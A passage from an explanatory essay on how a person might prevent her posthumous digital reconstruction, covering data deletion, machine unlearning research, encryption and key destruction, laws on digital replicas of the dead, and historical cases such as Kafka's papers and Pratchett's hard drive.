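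Decoys protect the teacher's reputation better than they protect her from reconstruction. An observer who has saved all her deleted posts may be unsure which ones embarrassed her, but a reviver would not need to know and would use them all. She could instead plant false posts to mislead a reviver about who she was. That might make the reconstruction less like her, but it would also make a damaged or contradictory mind more likely, which is also the risk of partial deletion.

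### Removing it from a trained model

If the transcript was in a language model's training data, deleting the text doesn't change the model. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and doesn't store the transcript separately among them. Most text that a model is trained on only once probably can't be recovered, but some can. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, including names and phone numbers that had appeared in only one training document.

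Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The sure way is to retrain the model from scratch without that data. For a large model this costs millions of dollars, so no developer will do it to remove one message. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposes a less expensive method. The developer splits the training data into separate portions, trains one model on each and combines the models' answers. If someone asks for a deletion, the developer retrains only the model trained on that person's data. But large language models need to learn from all of their data together, so developers don't build them this way.

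Approximate methods start from the finished model and change it a little. In one of the simplest, the developer runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make the teacher's transcript less likely instead of more likely. If the developer goes too far, the model loses other abilities, so most methods also train it on unrelated text to limit the damage.

To check whether a model has forgotten data, a tester needs to know how it would behave if it had never seen the data. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made this possible by inventing 200 authors and writing 20 questions and answers about each. They trained a model on all of them, tried standard methods for making it forget some of the authors, and compared the results with a model trained only on the others. None of the methods came close to reproducing the second model's behaviour.

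A model can also seem to have forgotten information in a question-and-answer test while the information is still in its weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used unlearning to suppress a set of facts, then retrained the model on some of them. The facts were unrelated, so relearning some could not have taught the model the others. It regained 88 per cent of its original accuracy on the facts held back from retraining, which shows that unlearning had mostly hidden them rather than removed them.

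Sometimes the knowledge returns without anyone trying to recover it. People often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it will run on cheaper computers. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how this rounding affects unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. Before rounding, the models retained an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten. After heavy rounding, they retained 83 per cent, probably because these methods change the weights so slightly that rounding cancels the change.

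Two other results from 2025 are more encouraging. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a fresh or partly scrambled model to imitate the outputs of one that had been through unlearning. The new model learned the behaviour but not the hidden knowledge, which was much harder to restore by retraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of the data before training. The resulting models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material, although they could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt. Neither team was trying to remove information about a person, but their findings suggest that keeping the teacher's transcript out of the training data is far more reliable than removing it afterwards.

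All these methods depend on the developer still controlling the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it with a corrected version, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. They can keep using the old version, and anyone who has only the corrected version can try to retrain it as Deeb and Roger did.

General-purpose models probably pose little risk to the teacher, because her data was a tiny part of their training and the original text would be far more useful to a reviver. A chatbot that her family commissioned from her archive is riskier, because it concentrates what a reviver would want. But it contains little besides information about her, so whoever controls it can delete the whole thing and doesn't need unlearning.

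### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose there are n copies of the message, and each has the same chance s of surviving until a reviver looks for it. A single copy is lost with probability 1 − s. If the copies are independent, all n are lost with probability (1 − s)^n, so the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

With an invented value of 0.1 for s, the results are:

| Copies left | Chance that at least one survives |
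|---|---|
| 20 | 88% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 1 | 10% |

The last few deletions help the most. Deleting one of twenty copies lowers the chance by just over one percentage point, while deleting the last copy lowers it by ten. Someone who deletes half of her twenty copies gets about a quarter of the benefit of deleting them all.

Real copies are not independent. If fifteen of the twenty are in one company's data centres, a single bankruptcy or closed account might destroy all fifteen. Counting those fifteen as one leaves six independent copies and a 47 per cent chance that something survives. If all twenty survive or disappear together, the chance is 10 per cent. Shared causes of loss therefore help the teacher, as does keeping everything in one place that she can later wipe.

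The copies also don't have equal chances of surviving. Old phones break and people forget their passwords, but archives exist to preserve things. Suppose nineteen copies each have a one in ten chance of surviving and the twentieth, in a well-run archive, has a nine in ten chance. The probability that at least one survives is nearly 99 per cent. If she tracks down and deletes the other nineteen, the probability is still 90 per cent. People can also make new copies from a surviving one, so the number may grow after she has finished counting.

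The rate at which web pages disappear gives some idea of s. The Pew Research Center (2024), in *When Online Content Disappears*, found that 38 per cent of a sample of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible ten years later. If pages kept disappearing at that rate, about 9 per cent would be left after fifty years and under 1 per cent after a hundred. With twenty independent copies, the chance that at least one would survive a hundred years is about 15 per cent. On these figures, neglect alone would erase most of what the teacher left, if the reviver arrived late enough.

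But Pew drew its sample from Common Crawl's archives, so the researchers knew about the missing pages only because someone had copied them. A page that has gone from the live web may still exist elsewhere. The figures show how quickly website owners lose or remove things, but a reviver would start with the archives.

### Destroying the key

If the teacher encrypts her archive before uploading it, nobody can read any copy without the key, which is typically only 32 bytes long. Destroying the key makes every copy useless, wherever it is. Engineers call this cryptographic erasure. Suppose each of twenty encrypted copies has a one in ten chance of surviving, and so does the key, which is written on a single piece of paper. A reviver needs both the key and a copy, so the chance of a readable archive is about 9 per cent, compared with 88 per cent without encryption.

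This works only for copies that she encrypted. The colleague's phone decrypted the voice message to play it, and the transcript on the school's page was never secret. She also has to be sure that no second copy of the key exists, for instance in her cloud provider's password recovery system.

In 2009 Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues at the University of Washington tried to make encryption keys disappear automatically. Their system, *Vanish*, encrypted a message with a random key and split the key into pieces, a set number of which were enough to rebuild it. It scattered the pieces across the computers of a public file-sharing network with about a million members. These computers routinely dropped stored data after some hours. Once too few pieces remained to rebuild the key, nobody could read the message, including its author. Neither the sender nor the recipient had to delete anything.

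The following year Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues broke Vanish, which relied on strangers' computers to delete data but couldn't prevent their owners from keeping it. *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* describes how they joined the network under many false identities, so that other computers kept sending them data to store. They saved all of it before it expired, and could recover the keys of more than 99 per cent of Vanish messages. The attack cost about a hundredth of what Vanish's designers had estimated.

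An encrypted copy in someone else's hands still contains the message even if the key is gone, and it stays unreadable only as long as nobody finds a way to decrypt it without the key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that both had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased AI models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they were there all along. The companies are moving their own systems to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and don't share the problem.

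This doesn't mean that anyone can read the teacher's archive. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" is imminent. The new standards replace the methods that computers use to agree on a key over the internet and to sign messages. People usually encrypt stored files with a different kind of cipher, and the announcement doesn't show that those ciphers are weaker than people thought.

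It does show that trusted encryption can have unnoticed flaws, and that AI can find them. A company can re-encrypt the files it holds, but the teacher can't re-encrypt a copy that a thief took in 2026. If there were a 50 per cent chance (an arbitrary figure) that somebody breaks her cipher before a reviver comes looking, the 9 per cent above would become 48. Destroying the key is still worthwhile, especially for copies she can't reach, but she should also erase the encrypted file where she can.

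### What deletion costs

When the teacher deletes a copy of the message, her children won't have that copy either. They may not care about the message now but may badly want to hear her voice in ten years. If she persuades her colleague to erase it too, she takes back something she gave to a friend.

Historians would also lose evidence. Martha Ballard, a midwife in Maine, kept a diary from 1785 to 1812 that recorded births, weather and household chores. Earlier historians dismissed much of it as trivial, but Laurel Thatcher Ulrich used those entries in *A Midwife's Tale* (1990) to reconstruct the working life of a community that official records mostly left out. A teacher's messages about her pupils might be just as valuable one day. And if only people who fear revival delete their archives, historians will get a distorted picture.

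Thorough deletion also rules out benign revival, and she can't reverse it if she changes her mind or if the world turns out to be less hostile than she expected. Encrypting the archive and leaving the key with her children would postpone the decision, but her protection would depend on what they do with the key after she dies.

Deleting only the dull records, such as her location history and old payslips, would make her harder to identify, and she would hardly miss them. But if Turchin is right about which facts matter, the records her family will want to keep are the ones a reviver would find most useful.

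## Do-not-reconstruct directives in law

Some traces of the teacher will survive on her colleague's phone and in archives she has never heard of, however carefully she deletes her data. She can't destroy those traces, but she can try to forbid people to use them to rebuild her. A will has little power over most of what she leaves behind, even though it is the obvious place for a do-not-reconstruct directive.

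### What a will can do

A will disposes of property, so the teacher can use hers to leave her daughter the two old phones and the copyright in her longer messages, which normally belongs to whoever wrote them. But *Governing ghostbots* (Harbinja, Edwards and McVey, 2023) explains that the law generally treats personal data as something nobody owns. The teacher therefore can't leave the facts of her life to one person and withhold them from everyone else. The recording on the colleague's phone isn't hers to give away, and the files in her cloud account are on a company's computers, under a contract that may end when she dies.

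Courts also treat gifts differently from personal wishes. An executor must give a house to the person named in the will, but in English law a request for cremation generally doesn't bind anyone. A clause in a will forbidding reconstruction looks more like a request for cremation than a gift.

Even if the sentence did bind people, somebody would have to enforce it. In Britain and the United States, claims for defamation and invasion of privacy mostly end at death, so her executor can't bring them on her behalf. The executor may also be the relative who wants the chatbot. In one American case, a family made an AI version of a dead man to deliver a victim statement in court. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) reports on a panel where his sister, Stacey Wales, spoke about it. Executors also usually finish their work within a few years, once they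 have paid the estate's debts and distributed its assets.

The teacher can make her will somewhat stronger. She could leave her copyrights to a friend who shares her views and could object to copying for seventy years after her death. This wouldn't stop a reviver who learned facts from her letters without reproducing the wording, because copyright doesn't cover facts. She could also make her son's inheritance conditional on his not commissioning a reconstruction. Courts strike out conditions that require a crime or discourage marriage. This condition does neither, so it would probably stand, but it would bind only her son.

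A trust lasts longer than an executor. The actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, used one to hold his publicity rights (the rights to control commercial use of his name, voice and likeness). *A Right to Be Left Dead* (Bartholomew, 2024) reports that the trust had instructions to block such use for 25 years and then pass the rights to a charity. Experts doubt that this will keep him out of advertisements, because a charity has a duty to make good use of its assets.

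### The "do not bot me" clause

Harbinja and colleagues want the law to give these instructions more force. They call any digital imitation of a dead person a "ghostbot" and propose letting people refuse to become one by writing a "do not bot me" clause. The clause could go in a will or in the settings some platforms offer for what happens to an account after death. It would be binding unless there was good evidence that the public interest required otherwise.

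To make this work, they suggest a searchable register of refusals. A company asked to make a ghostbot would have to check the register first, and could face civil or even criminal penalties if it ignored a refusal. If the teacher had told a platform to delete her data at death, the platform could start automatically once it had proof that she had died, before a reluctant executor could cancel the request. But Harbinja and colleagues point out that platforms have no international system for recognising death certificates electronically. It is also unclear what happens when a platform setting contradicts a will.

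The register would largely solve the problem of who can sue, because a regulator could inspect a company's orders without waiting for a relative to complain. It would have less effect on a stranger running an open-weight model at home, because there would be no company to inspect. The register would also create a new trace by publicly listing people who are afraid of being reconstructed. It could avoid this by storing hashes, as California's deletion site does, but a company that searched for a woman under her maiden name might then find no match.

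The public-interest exception is harder to fix, and it needs to be much narrower in a directive on revival than in one on chatbots. For chatbots, it might cover a museum exhibit about a politician, which seems reasonable. But a future society could also claim a public interest in reviving people as witnesses to the early twenty-first century, and historical curiosity is one of the more likely motives for reviving an obscure person against her wishes.

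### Deleting the source data

*The Law of Digital Resurrection* (Haneman, 2025) proposes regulating the data used to digitally resurrect people, but not resurrection itself. The dead would have a right to have this data deleted, which their estates could exercise for a limited time. Haneman thinks existing law is probably enough to stop unauthorised commercial resurrections.

A deletion right is easier to apply than a ban on ghostbots. A judge would only have to determine whether a company still held the teacher's messages, not whether a chatbot resembled her closely enough to be banned. Unlike an unenforced directive, deletion also works against people who ignore the law. If the teacher mainly fears hostile revival, Haneman's right would do more for her than a "do not bot me" clause.

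An estate's right to have a dead person's data deleted would have the same limits as a living person's, since the estate can't demand the deletion of copies it doesn't know about. The decision would also pass to whoever runs the estate. If that is the person's children and they want to keep the archive, they could let the deadline for requests pass. A deadline is reasonable because companies would otherwise have to answer requests about people who died generations ago. But if a forgotten storage company sells its old files after the deadline, the estate can do nothing about it.

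Deletion also removes too much for someone who objects only to a reconstruction and wants to leave her family the photographs. The estate could save a copy before asking the company to delete its own, but then her protection depends on what the family does with that copy.

### A right for performers

Bartholomew's article in the *California Law Review* proposes a much narrower right than its title suggests. It begins with how American law treats the interests of the dead. Claims about dignity and privacy mostly end at death, but consumer protection continues, so an estate can still sue a company that falsely implies a dead singer endorsed its product. Property passes to heirs, with some limits. Bartholomew argues that existing law deals well enough with chatbots for mourners and with false endorsements, but not with entertainment, where a studio can use old performances to generate new ones.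 The article therefore proposes a property right in reanimated performances, with three main rules.

Under the rule on instructions, platforms would have to offer a clear option to delete everything at death, so that neither the family nor the platform could use it. People could also give up the right and let anyone reanimate them. A state registry could record this choice, or heirs could give up the right by ceasing to pay a small annual fee.

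The right would last twenty years, about one generation. That would give heirs time to collect the dead person's recordings and a studio time to finish a film whose star has died. After that, anyone could use the persona. Bartholomew worries that longer terms would fill screens with the same dead stars and leave less room for new ones.

Finally, the right would cover only people who had used their persona commercially while alive. Everyone else's persona would be free for anyone to use after their death.

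The teacher would benefit from the deletion option, but she never sold her face or voice, so she would have no right against reanimation. Bartholomew accepts that this rule conflicts with the wishes of people who want no commercial use of themselves before or after death. Bartholomew considers the loss worthwhile, mainly because researchers could train AI on the faces and voices of the dead without paying for permission.

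Bartholomew hopes the twenty-year right will encourage heirs to gather recordings from old phones and ageing friends in time to build "as exact a replica of the decedent as possible". This would help historians, but it would also create the archive a hostile reviver needs.

### How far the dead should control the living

Bartholomew gives several reasons for keeping the right narrow. The dead can't feel embarrassed, and even their families' distress fades with time. People who write instructions can't foresee new conditions or respond to them, so the living are better placed to decide how to use what the dead leave behind. This is the old objection to the "dead hand", which Bartholomew traces to Thomas Jefferson. Strict control would also hinder free speech, honest reassessment of dead presidents and pop stars, and research, which has always used the bodies and papers of the dead.

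Much of this argument is persuasive for chatbots and holograms. A biographer can build an imitation of a dead politician to teach the public how he argued, without the politician feeling anything. Giving his grandchildren a right to forbid it would mainly protect his reputation from scrutiny.

Revival differs from imitation because the revived person can feel. Bartholomew argues that privacy and security harms matter only while a person is alive. A revived teacher would be alive in the relevant sense, whether or not she was the same woman, so by Bartholomew's own standard harms to her would matter. The article's argument for weak rights therefore applies to imitations and does not support letting revivers do as they please.

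Two of Bartholomew's own examples suggest a stricter rule for revival. American law doesn't let relatives inherit a dead person's eggs or sperm without clear proof that the person wanted to have children after death. It also forbids taking organs for transplant unless someone has chosen to donate them. Revival uses what somebody left behind to bring a person into existence, so it seems closer to posthumous reproduction than to casting James Dean in a new film.

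The dead-hand objection still has some force. The teacher is writing in 2026 about a world that may not exist until 2150, and by then revival might be safe, pleasant and easy to leave. A permanent ban would keep her out of that world too. But waiting does little harm if later generations respect the ban and keep the archive, because they can still reconsider, while nobody can undo a revival that traps her.

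The objection also leaves out a directive's benefit to the living. Harbinja and colleagues cite the legal scholar Davey, who argues that people hold back while they are alive if they fear what others will do with their secrets after they die. Bartholomew similarly argues that people might stop posting online if their words could become a permanent chatbot. A reliable directive would let the teacher write more freely now.

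Bartholomew also thinks existing law can handle the worst abuses, because families can sue over conduct outrageous enough to cause severe distress. A widow could sue someone who sent her a cruel avatar of her husband, but this remedy would fail if a laboratory revived the teacher a century after the last person who knew her had died, because no relative would be left to be distressed.

### The law in late 2026

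Under Recital 27, the GDPR does not apply to dead people's data, but each member state may make its own rules, and several have done so.

France has gone furthest towards giving people a say over their data after they die. A 2016 law lets anyone leave directives on the storage, deletion and disclosure of their personal data after death. A general directive covers all of a person's data, and a particular one covers the data that one organisation holds. People can name someone to carry out their directives and demand that the companies concerned comply. If they name nobody, their heirs can do this. A company can't remove these rights in its terms of service. The law also provided for a central register of general directives, but years later the government still hadn't issued the decree needed to set it up.

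Other countries rely more on relatives. In Italy, people with a family reason or another legitimate interest can use a dead person's GDPR rights, including erasure. For online services, a person can forbid this in writing before death. Estonia requires heirs' consent for most uses of a dead person's data for ten years. Denmark applies its data protection rules for ten years after death. China lets close relatives see, correct and delete a dead person's data unless that person arranged otherwise. The United Kingdom gives heirs no such rights.

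Relatives in Europe may also have claims of their own under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. In *ML v Slovakia* (2021), a parent won a case over the publication of "tawdry" photographs of a dead son. Harbinja and colleagues think a family member might use the same argument against a ghostbot's disclosures. But the right belongs to the living relative, so it offers no protection once the family has died.

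Most US states, including New York and California, have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, which governs who can see a dead person's online accounts. Instructions given in a platform's own tool override those in a will, which override the terms of service. The teacher can therefore stop her executor from reading her messages. But Bartholomew points out that platforms decide which options their tools offer and needn't include permanent deletion. The Act also forbids executors from using their authority over an account to impersonate its owner, which might rule out a chatbot that speaks as the teacher. However, the Act doesn't mention reconstruction, and the impersonation rule wouldn't bind a stranger who got hold of the messages later.

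American laws on replicas vary by state, and only about half of the states recognise any publicity right after death. New York's section 50-f, in force since 2021, protects people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died. It also protects professional performers against digital replicas "so realistic that a reasonable observer would believe" they were watching the real person. The original version let producers avoid liability by including a conspicuous disclaimer, and the state tightened the section in December 2025. California's AB 1836, in force since January 2025, extended the state's publicity law to digital replicas of the dead in films and recordings, with exceptions for uses such as news, parody and documentaries. *AI Twin Laws Reshape Athlete Likeness Rights* (Blake, 2026) lists Washington as another state with a law on AI replicas.

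Tennessee's ELVIS Act is broader because it covers everybody's voice. According to *ELVIS Act Explained* (2026), a guide from Afterlife AI, a company that sells digital afterlives, an estate can sue anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised clone or distributes a tool built to make one. But the estate makes the decisions. The singer Dolly Parton said in 2023 that she would have to decide how much she wanted to be involved with this technology. She died in Nashville in August 2026, and her estate now makes that decision.

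Congress has considered the NO FAKES Act, which would create the first federal right over AI replicas of a person's voice and likeness. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reported in June that the bill was waiting for a committee vote.

Denmark's law on digital imitations is also still a bill. Nine parties agreed on the plan in June 2025, according to the Danish Ministry of Culture. An early version was due to take effect on 31 March 2026 (Teilmann-Lock, 2025, *Copyright extension*) and a later one on 1 July, but both dates passed. *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (Euronews, 2026) reported the bill's introduction in October. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, told the newspaper B.T. that she hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year. Parliament would have to approve it first.

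The Danish draft described in EPRS (2026) would require anyone who wanted to make a realistic imitation of a person available to the public to get that person's consent. The protection would last for fifty years after death, and satire and parody would generally be exempt. People could use EU rules on illegal content to make platforms remove imitations, but the sharer would face no fine or prison sentence. The draft would put these rules in the copyright act. In a question published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, a member asked the minister why, citing the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz, who had called this the wrong framework. Copyright is an odd basis for a rule meant to stop sharing, because it exists to help people license and sell their work.

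| Law | Who is protected | Against what | How long after death | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, data directives | Anyone | Organisations that keep or disclose data against instructions | No fixed period | A person the directive names, or the heirs |
| Estonia, data protection | Anyone | Most uses of data without the heirs' consent | 10 years (20 for a child) | The heirs |
| New York and California, account access | Account holders | Disclosure of messages against instructions | No fixed period | The platform, by refusing access |
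| New York, section 50-f | Performers, and people whose likeness had commercial value | Replicas in new performances; use in advertising and merchandise | 40 years | Heirs who have registered a claim |
| California, publicity law with AB 1836 | People whose likeness had commercial value | Replicas in films and recordings; use in advertising and merchandise | 70 years | Heirs who have registered a claim |
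| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Anyone | Voice clones that someone publishes or sells with, and tools built to make them | 10 years, or longer while the estate uses the voice | The estate |
| Denmark (bill) | Anyone | Sharing realistic imitations with the public | 50 years | Platforms and regulators, after a complaint |

New York's and California's replica laws would almost certainly not cover the teacher, because her likeness has no commercial value. If she lived in France, she could issue directives ordering a company to delete her messages or not to disclose them. But these directives deal with keeping, deleting and disclosing data, so a company that lawfully kept her archive could argue that the law does not cover an instruction not to reconstruct her.

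Most of the time limits are too short to protect against revival. If the teacher died in 2030, Tennessee's minimum protection would end in 2040, New York's in 2070, Denmark's in 2080 and California's in 2100. Indiana and Oklahoma, which have the longest fixed terms Bartholomew mentions, protect publicity rights for a century, until 2130. Someone who revived the teacher in 2150 would break none of these laws. Legislators chose the limits to balance heirs' income against public use. Income from a dead person's image usually falls with time, but the danger of revival probably grows as the technology improves.

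### What silence should mean

Most people will die without leaving a directive, so the law needs a default. An opt-out rule lets anyone reconstruct a dead person who did not forbid it, while an opt-in rule allows reconstruction only if the person agreed to it.

The legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki tested how much consent matters to the public in an experiment that De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent* (2024) summarises. American adults read about a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident, after which a company offers her friends a digital version of her. Participants were randomly assigned to read either that she had consented to this or that she had not. They then rated how socially acceptable it would be to go ahead, on a five-point scale. With consent, 58 per cent found it acceptable and about 40 per cent did not. Without consent, 3 per cent found it acceptable. Asked about themselves,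 59 per cent disagreed with being digitally resurrected.

The gap between 58 and 3 per cent is too large for wording alone to explain, and it strongly supports enforcing refusals. It is weaker evidence on defaults, because the experiment compared consent with refusal and didn't test cases where the person had stated no preference. De Gruyter also doesn't give the number of participants, so the exact percentages call for some caution.

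The 59 per cent figure is more useful here. Suppose that 1,000 people divide as Iwasaki's participants did, and that one in five in each group records a wish (an invented rate). Of the 590 who object to their own resurrection, 472 say nothing, and an opt-out rule fails them all. An opt-in rule leads to fewer mistakes, because only 328 of the other 410 say nothing and are deprived of a resurrection they might have wanted or at least wouldn't have minded.

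Harbinja and colleagues describe research by Morse and Birnhack on a "post-mortem privacy paradox", in which users say they want their data protected or deleted after death but don't use the settings that would do it. An opt-out rule, which allows reconstruction unless the person has objected, would treat their inaction as permission.

Iwasaki suggests an opt-in rule, under which people could be recreated after death only if they had agreed to it, as one way to protect the dead. The case for this rule seems good for chatbots, and stronger for revival because a revival that the person would have refused can't be undone. If someone who left no instructions would have wanted to come back, a later society can still change the rule, as long as the archive survives.

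An opt-in rule has a drawback that surveys about chatbots can't measure. It treats everyone who says nothing as if they had signed a directive, so law-abiding revivers would leave them alone. If the teacher would welcome a benign revival, she must say so in writing. Neither default affects revivers who ignore the law.

### Writing a usable directive

Until the law improves, the teacher can at least write a directive that a sympathetic court or archive could apply. "I do not want to be brought back" is too vague, because a chatbot company could reply that it never claimed to bring anyone back. Her directive should treat imitations, such as chatbots and voice clones, separately from any system that might have experiences. She may not mind her grandchildren hearing a synthetic version of her read a story but still refuse revival absolutely. The directive should also forbid making a reconstruction,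 even one kept private, since it could suffer just as much.

A person's do-not-reconstruct directive should cover traces that she doesn't own. For example, she could write, "This applies to every record from which someone could infer facts about me, whoever holds it, including my DNA and other people's messages to me." The directive can't bind a colleague who has a recording of her, but a company that receives the recording will know that she objected to its use.

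She then needs exceptions, or the directive will forbid things she is happy to allow. Her family should be free to keep, copy and search the archive, and historians should be free to quote from it. If she would accept revival under certain conditions, she should state them in a form that others can check. "Only if I can end or leave the arrangement at any time, and someone independent of the reviver confirms it" is easier to test than "Only if I would be happy", which leaves others to guess. It also addresses the central danger in Story's trap situations.

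The choice of enforcer matters more than the directive's wording. The enforcer should be someone who doesn't want a reconstruction, and the directive should name a replacement in case that person dies, and ideally an institution to take over after that. The same person can hold her copyrights and act under French law if it applies. A small fund would help pay for enforcement. She should give copies of the directive to the enforcer, her family and every archive that holds her records, because people won't know about a directive that is only in a sealed will at a solicitor's office.

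A directive that lasts "for as long as any trace of me survives" fits the danger better than one that lasts a set number of years. But a ban that long again raises the dead-hand objection, that the dead shouldn't control the living, so the person making it should also decide whether the enforcer may relax it. Someone who fears incompetent revivers might allow this once revival has a long record of going well, but someone who simply doesn't want to return should not.

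The last clause of the teacher's directive should cover what happens if somebody revives her anyway. Proposals about ghostbots treat deletion as the remedy, which is reasonable for software that feels nothing. It would be a terrible remedy for a being with experiences, who has her own interests and may disagree with the woman who signed the directive. The teacher should write that her refusal applies to creating such a being and never justifies destroying or neglecting one. Whoever enforces the directive should then try to protect the revived person from the reviver and get her independent help.

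### Likeness and minds

Even a perfect directive would be hard to enforce under likeness laws, because they protect how a person looks and sounds to an audience. A laboratory could revive the teacher under another name, with a different face and voice, and never show her to anyone. It would not have shared an imitation of her or confused any consumers, and no reasonable observer would have mistaken the result for her, which is New York's test. Yet a convincing video of her could break the Danish rules if somebody posted it, even though the video contained no mind.

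Data laws come closer to preventing reconstruction, because a reviver needs the data a person left behind. But these laws mostly regulate the organisations that hold the data, and they don't distinguish between using an archive to sell advertisements and using it to create a person.

Laws against human reproductive cloning are a better model for a ban on unauthorised revival. Many countries forbid creating a clone, regardless of what it would look like or whether anyone would profit. Prosecutors enforce these laws, so they don't depend on an heir who is willing to sue. A similar ban on unauthorised revival would not need to expire after twenty or seventy years. But it would have to specify which systems have experiences, and there is still no accepted test for that.

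## Whether a directive is obeyed, and whom it binds

Other people will decide whether to follow the teacher's directive when she can no longer complain. Nobody has tested a do-not-reconstruct directive against a reviver, but people have long left instructions about what others may do with their papers and likenesses.

Three famous examples show some of what can happen, but they can't show how often people obey, because they aren't a representative sample. Franz Kafka's instructions are widely known because his friend ignored them and published great novels. If an executor burns an unknown writer's drafts, nobody has a reason to write about it.

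### Kafka's papers

When Kafka died in June 1924, his parents asked his friend Max Brod to go through his desk. Brod found two notes addressed to him. The Bodleian Libraries in Oxford, which hold most of Kafka's papers, date them to 1921 and 1922. In one, Kafka asked him to burn every diary, manuscript, letter and sketch unread, and to ask other people for any they had and burn those too. In the other, he exempted six published works.

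Brod burned nothing. Cohen (2015), in *The Betrayed(?) Wills of Kafka and Brod*, reviews Brod's reasons. Brod had told Kafka to his face that he would refuse, so Kafka should have chosen someone else if he was serious. Kafka had also kept releasing stories for publication, and had been happier in his last year than when he wrote the notes. Brod admitted that the value of the work would have decided the matter even if he had been sure of Kafka's wishes.

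That admission is worrying for the teacher, because better wording would not have changed Brod's mind. Cohen, who is sympathetic to Brod, suggests that Kafka deliberately picked a trustee who would disobey. This could be true of Kafka, but anyone could say the same about any instruction left with a reluctant friend. Turchin similarly proposes that an AI should look behind a refusal for what the person really wanted. The novelist Milan Kundera accused Brod of setting a precedent for disobeying dead friends, though he conceded that he would have published the novels too.

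The law would have done little to enforce Kafka's instructions. He had given some of the manuscripts to Brod, and Cohen explains that even a valid will could not have ordered the destruction of someone else's papers. An instruction not to publish them had a stronger legal basis because authors have a moral right to control their work. But the people best placed to object had already agreed to publication. Kafka's father signed a contract giving Brod the right to publish, according to an extract from Benjamin Balint's *Kafka's Last Trial* on Literary Hub.

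Dora Diamant, Kafka's partner at the end of his life, was more obedient and burned some of his papers in front of him while he lay ill. Times Higher Education's *The lost chapters of a life in love and letters* reports that she later told Brod she had burned everything, believing this protected Kafka from publication. She had actually kept 20 notebooks and 35 letters. In 1933 the Gestapo raided her Berlin flat in search of Communist propaganda and took every paper in it.

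Diamant was loyal to Kafka, but she still lost his papers to the Gestapo, who weren't even looking for them. If the teacher's daughter keeps the archive private out of respect for her mother, she could lose it to a burglar or a creditor in the same way.

Brod's own instructions did not settle much either, although he had studied law and taken legal advice. He left the manuscripts to his secretary, Ilse Hoffe. An Israeli court ruled in 1974 that she could treat them as her own, and she sold the manuscript of *The Trial*. In 2012, 44 years after Brod's death, another court decided that the papers had never left his estate and belonged in a public library.

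### Pratchett's hard drive

The novelist Terry Pratchett, who died in 2015, wanted his unfinished work destroyed. The New Statesman (2023) explains that he didn't want people plundering his notes, as they had Tolkien's, or publishing his drafts, as they had Douglas Adams's. His friend Neil Gaiman, quoted in The Irish Times' *Terry Pratchett’s unpublished works destroyed by steamroller*, said Pratchett had asked for a steamroller to do it.

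In August 2017 Rob Wilkins, who manages Terry Pratchett's estate, took the writer's hard drive to a steam fair in Dorset. *Terry Pratchett’s Hard Drive Crushed According to His Wishes* (2017) reports that a six-and-a-half-tonne steamroller drove over the drive several times without completely destroying it, so Wilkins then put it through a stone crusher. The drive had held at least ten unpublished works. Outsiders can't check that no backup existed, but nothing from the drive seems to have appeared since.

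Then fans found more of Pratchett's work, short stories he had written for a regional newspaper in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly under the name Patrick Kearns. A reader called Chris Lawrence had cut one out in instalments and framed it on his wall. The Terry Pratchett Estate's *‘Lost stories’ of Sir Terry Pratchett to be published* describes how he alerted the estate, and how two other fans then searched decades of old newspapers and found the rest. The estate published twenty stories in 2023. Its *Another lost Terry Pratchett story found* reports that Wilkins was on his way to tell a literary festival that there would never be any more when he heard that someone had found another.

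The estate broke no promise, because Pratchett's wish concerned unpublished work and a newspaper had already printed these stories. But the people who knew his writing best were wrong about how much of it was left. The pseudonym hid the stories for about forty years, until a few people cared enough to look. Wilkins had to guess how Pratchett would have felt, and decided he would have been "tickled".

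### Williams's trust

Robin Williams's trust was more modest than either of these wishes, since it didn't try to destroy anything. It blocks commercial use of his image for 25 years, until August 2039, and CBS News reported that the block also covers holograms and digitally inserting him into films. The Windfall Foundation, a charity, receives the rights.

Taxes may have been part of the reason Robin Williams barred the use of his publicity rights for 25 years. At the time, Michael Jackson's estate was fighting the American tax authorities over the value of his publicity rights, and a right that can't be used for 25 years is presumably worth less. *Robin Williams’ Publicity Rights* (2015) notes that the trust also sought a charitable tax deduction. If so, this was an unusual case in which the dead person's wish was also in the estate's financial interest.

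In 2023 Disney used old recordings of Williams as the Genie from *Aladdin* in a short film. The A.V. Club's *Disney says it got permission to reuse old Genie dialogue* reports that his estate had agreed, and that Disney knew he hadn't wanted the recordings used in a new *Aladdin* film. This may have been proper, since the short was not an *Aladdin* film and the voice was really his. But it shows that representatives can approve something close to what the person refused.

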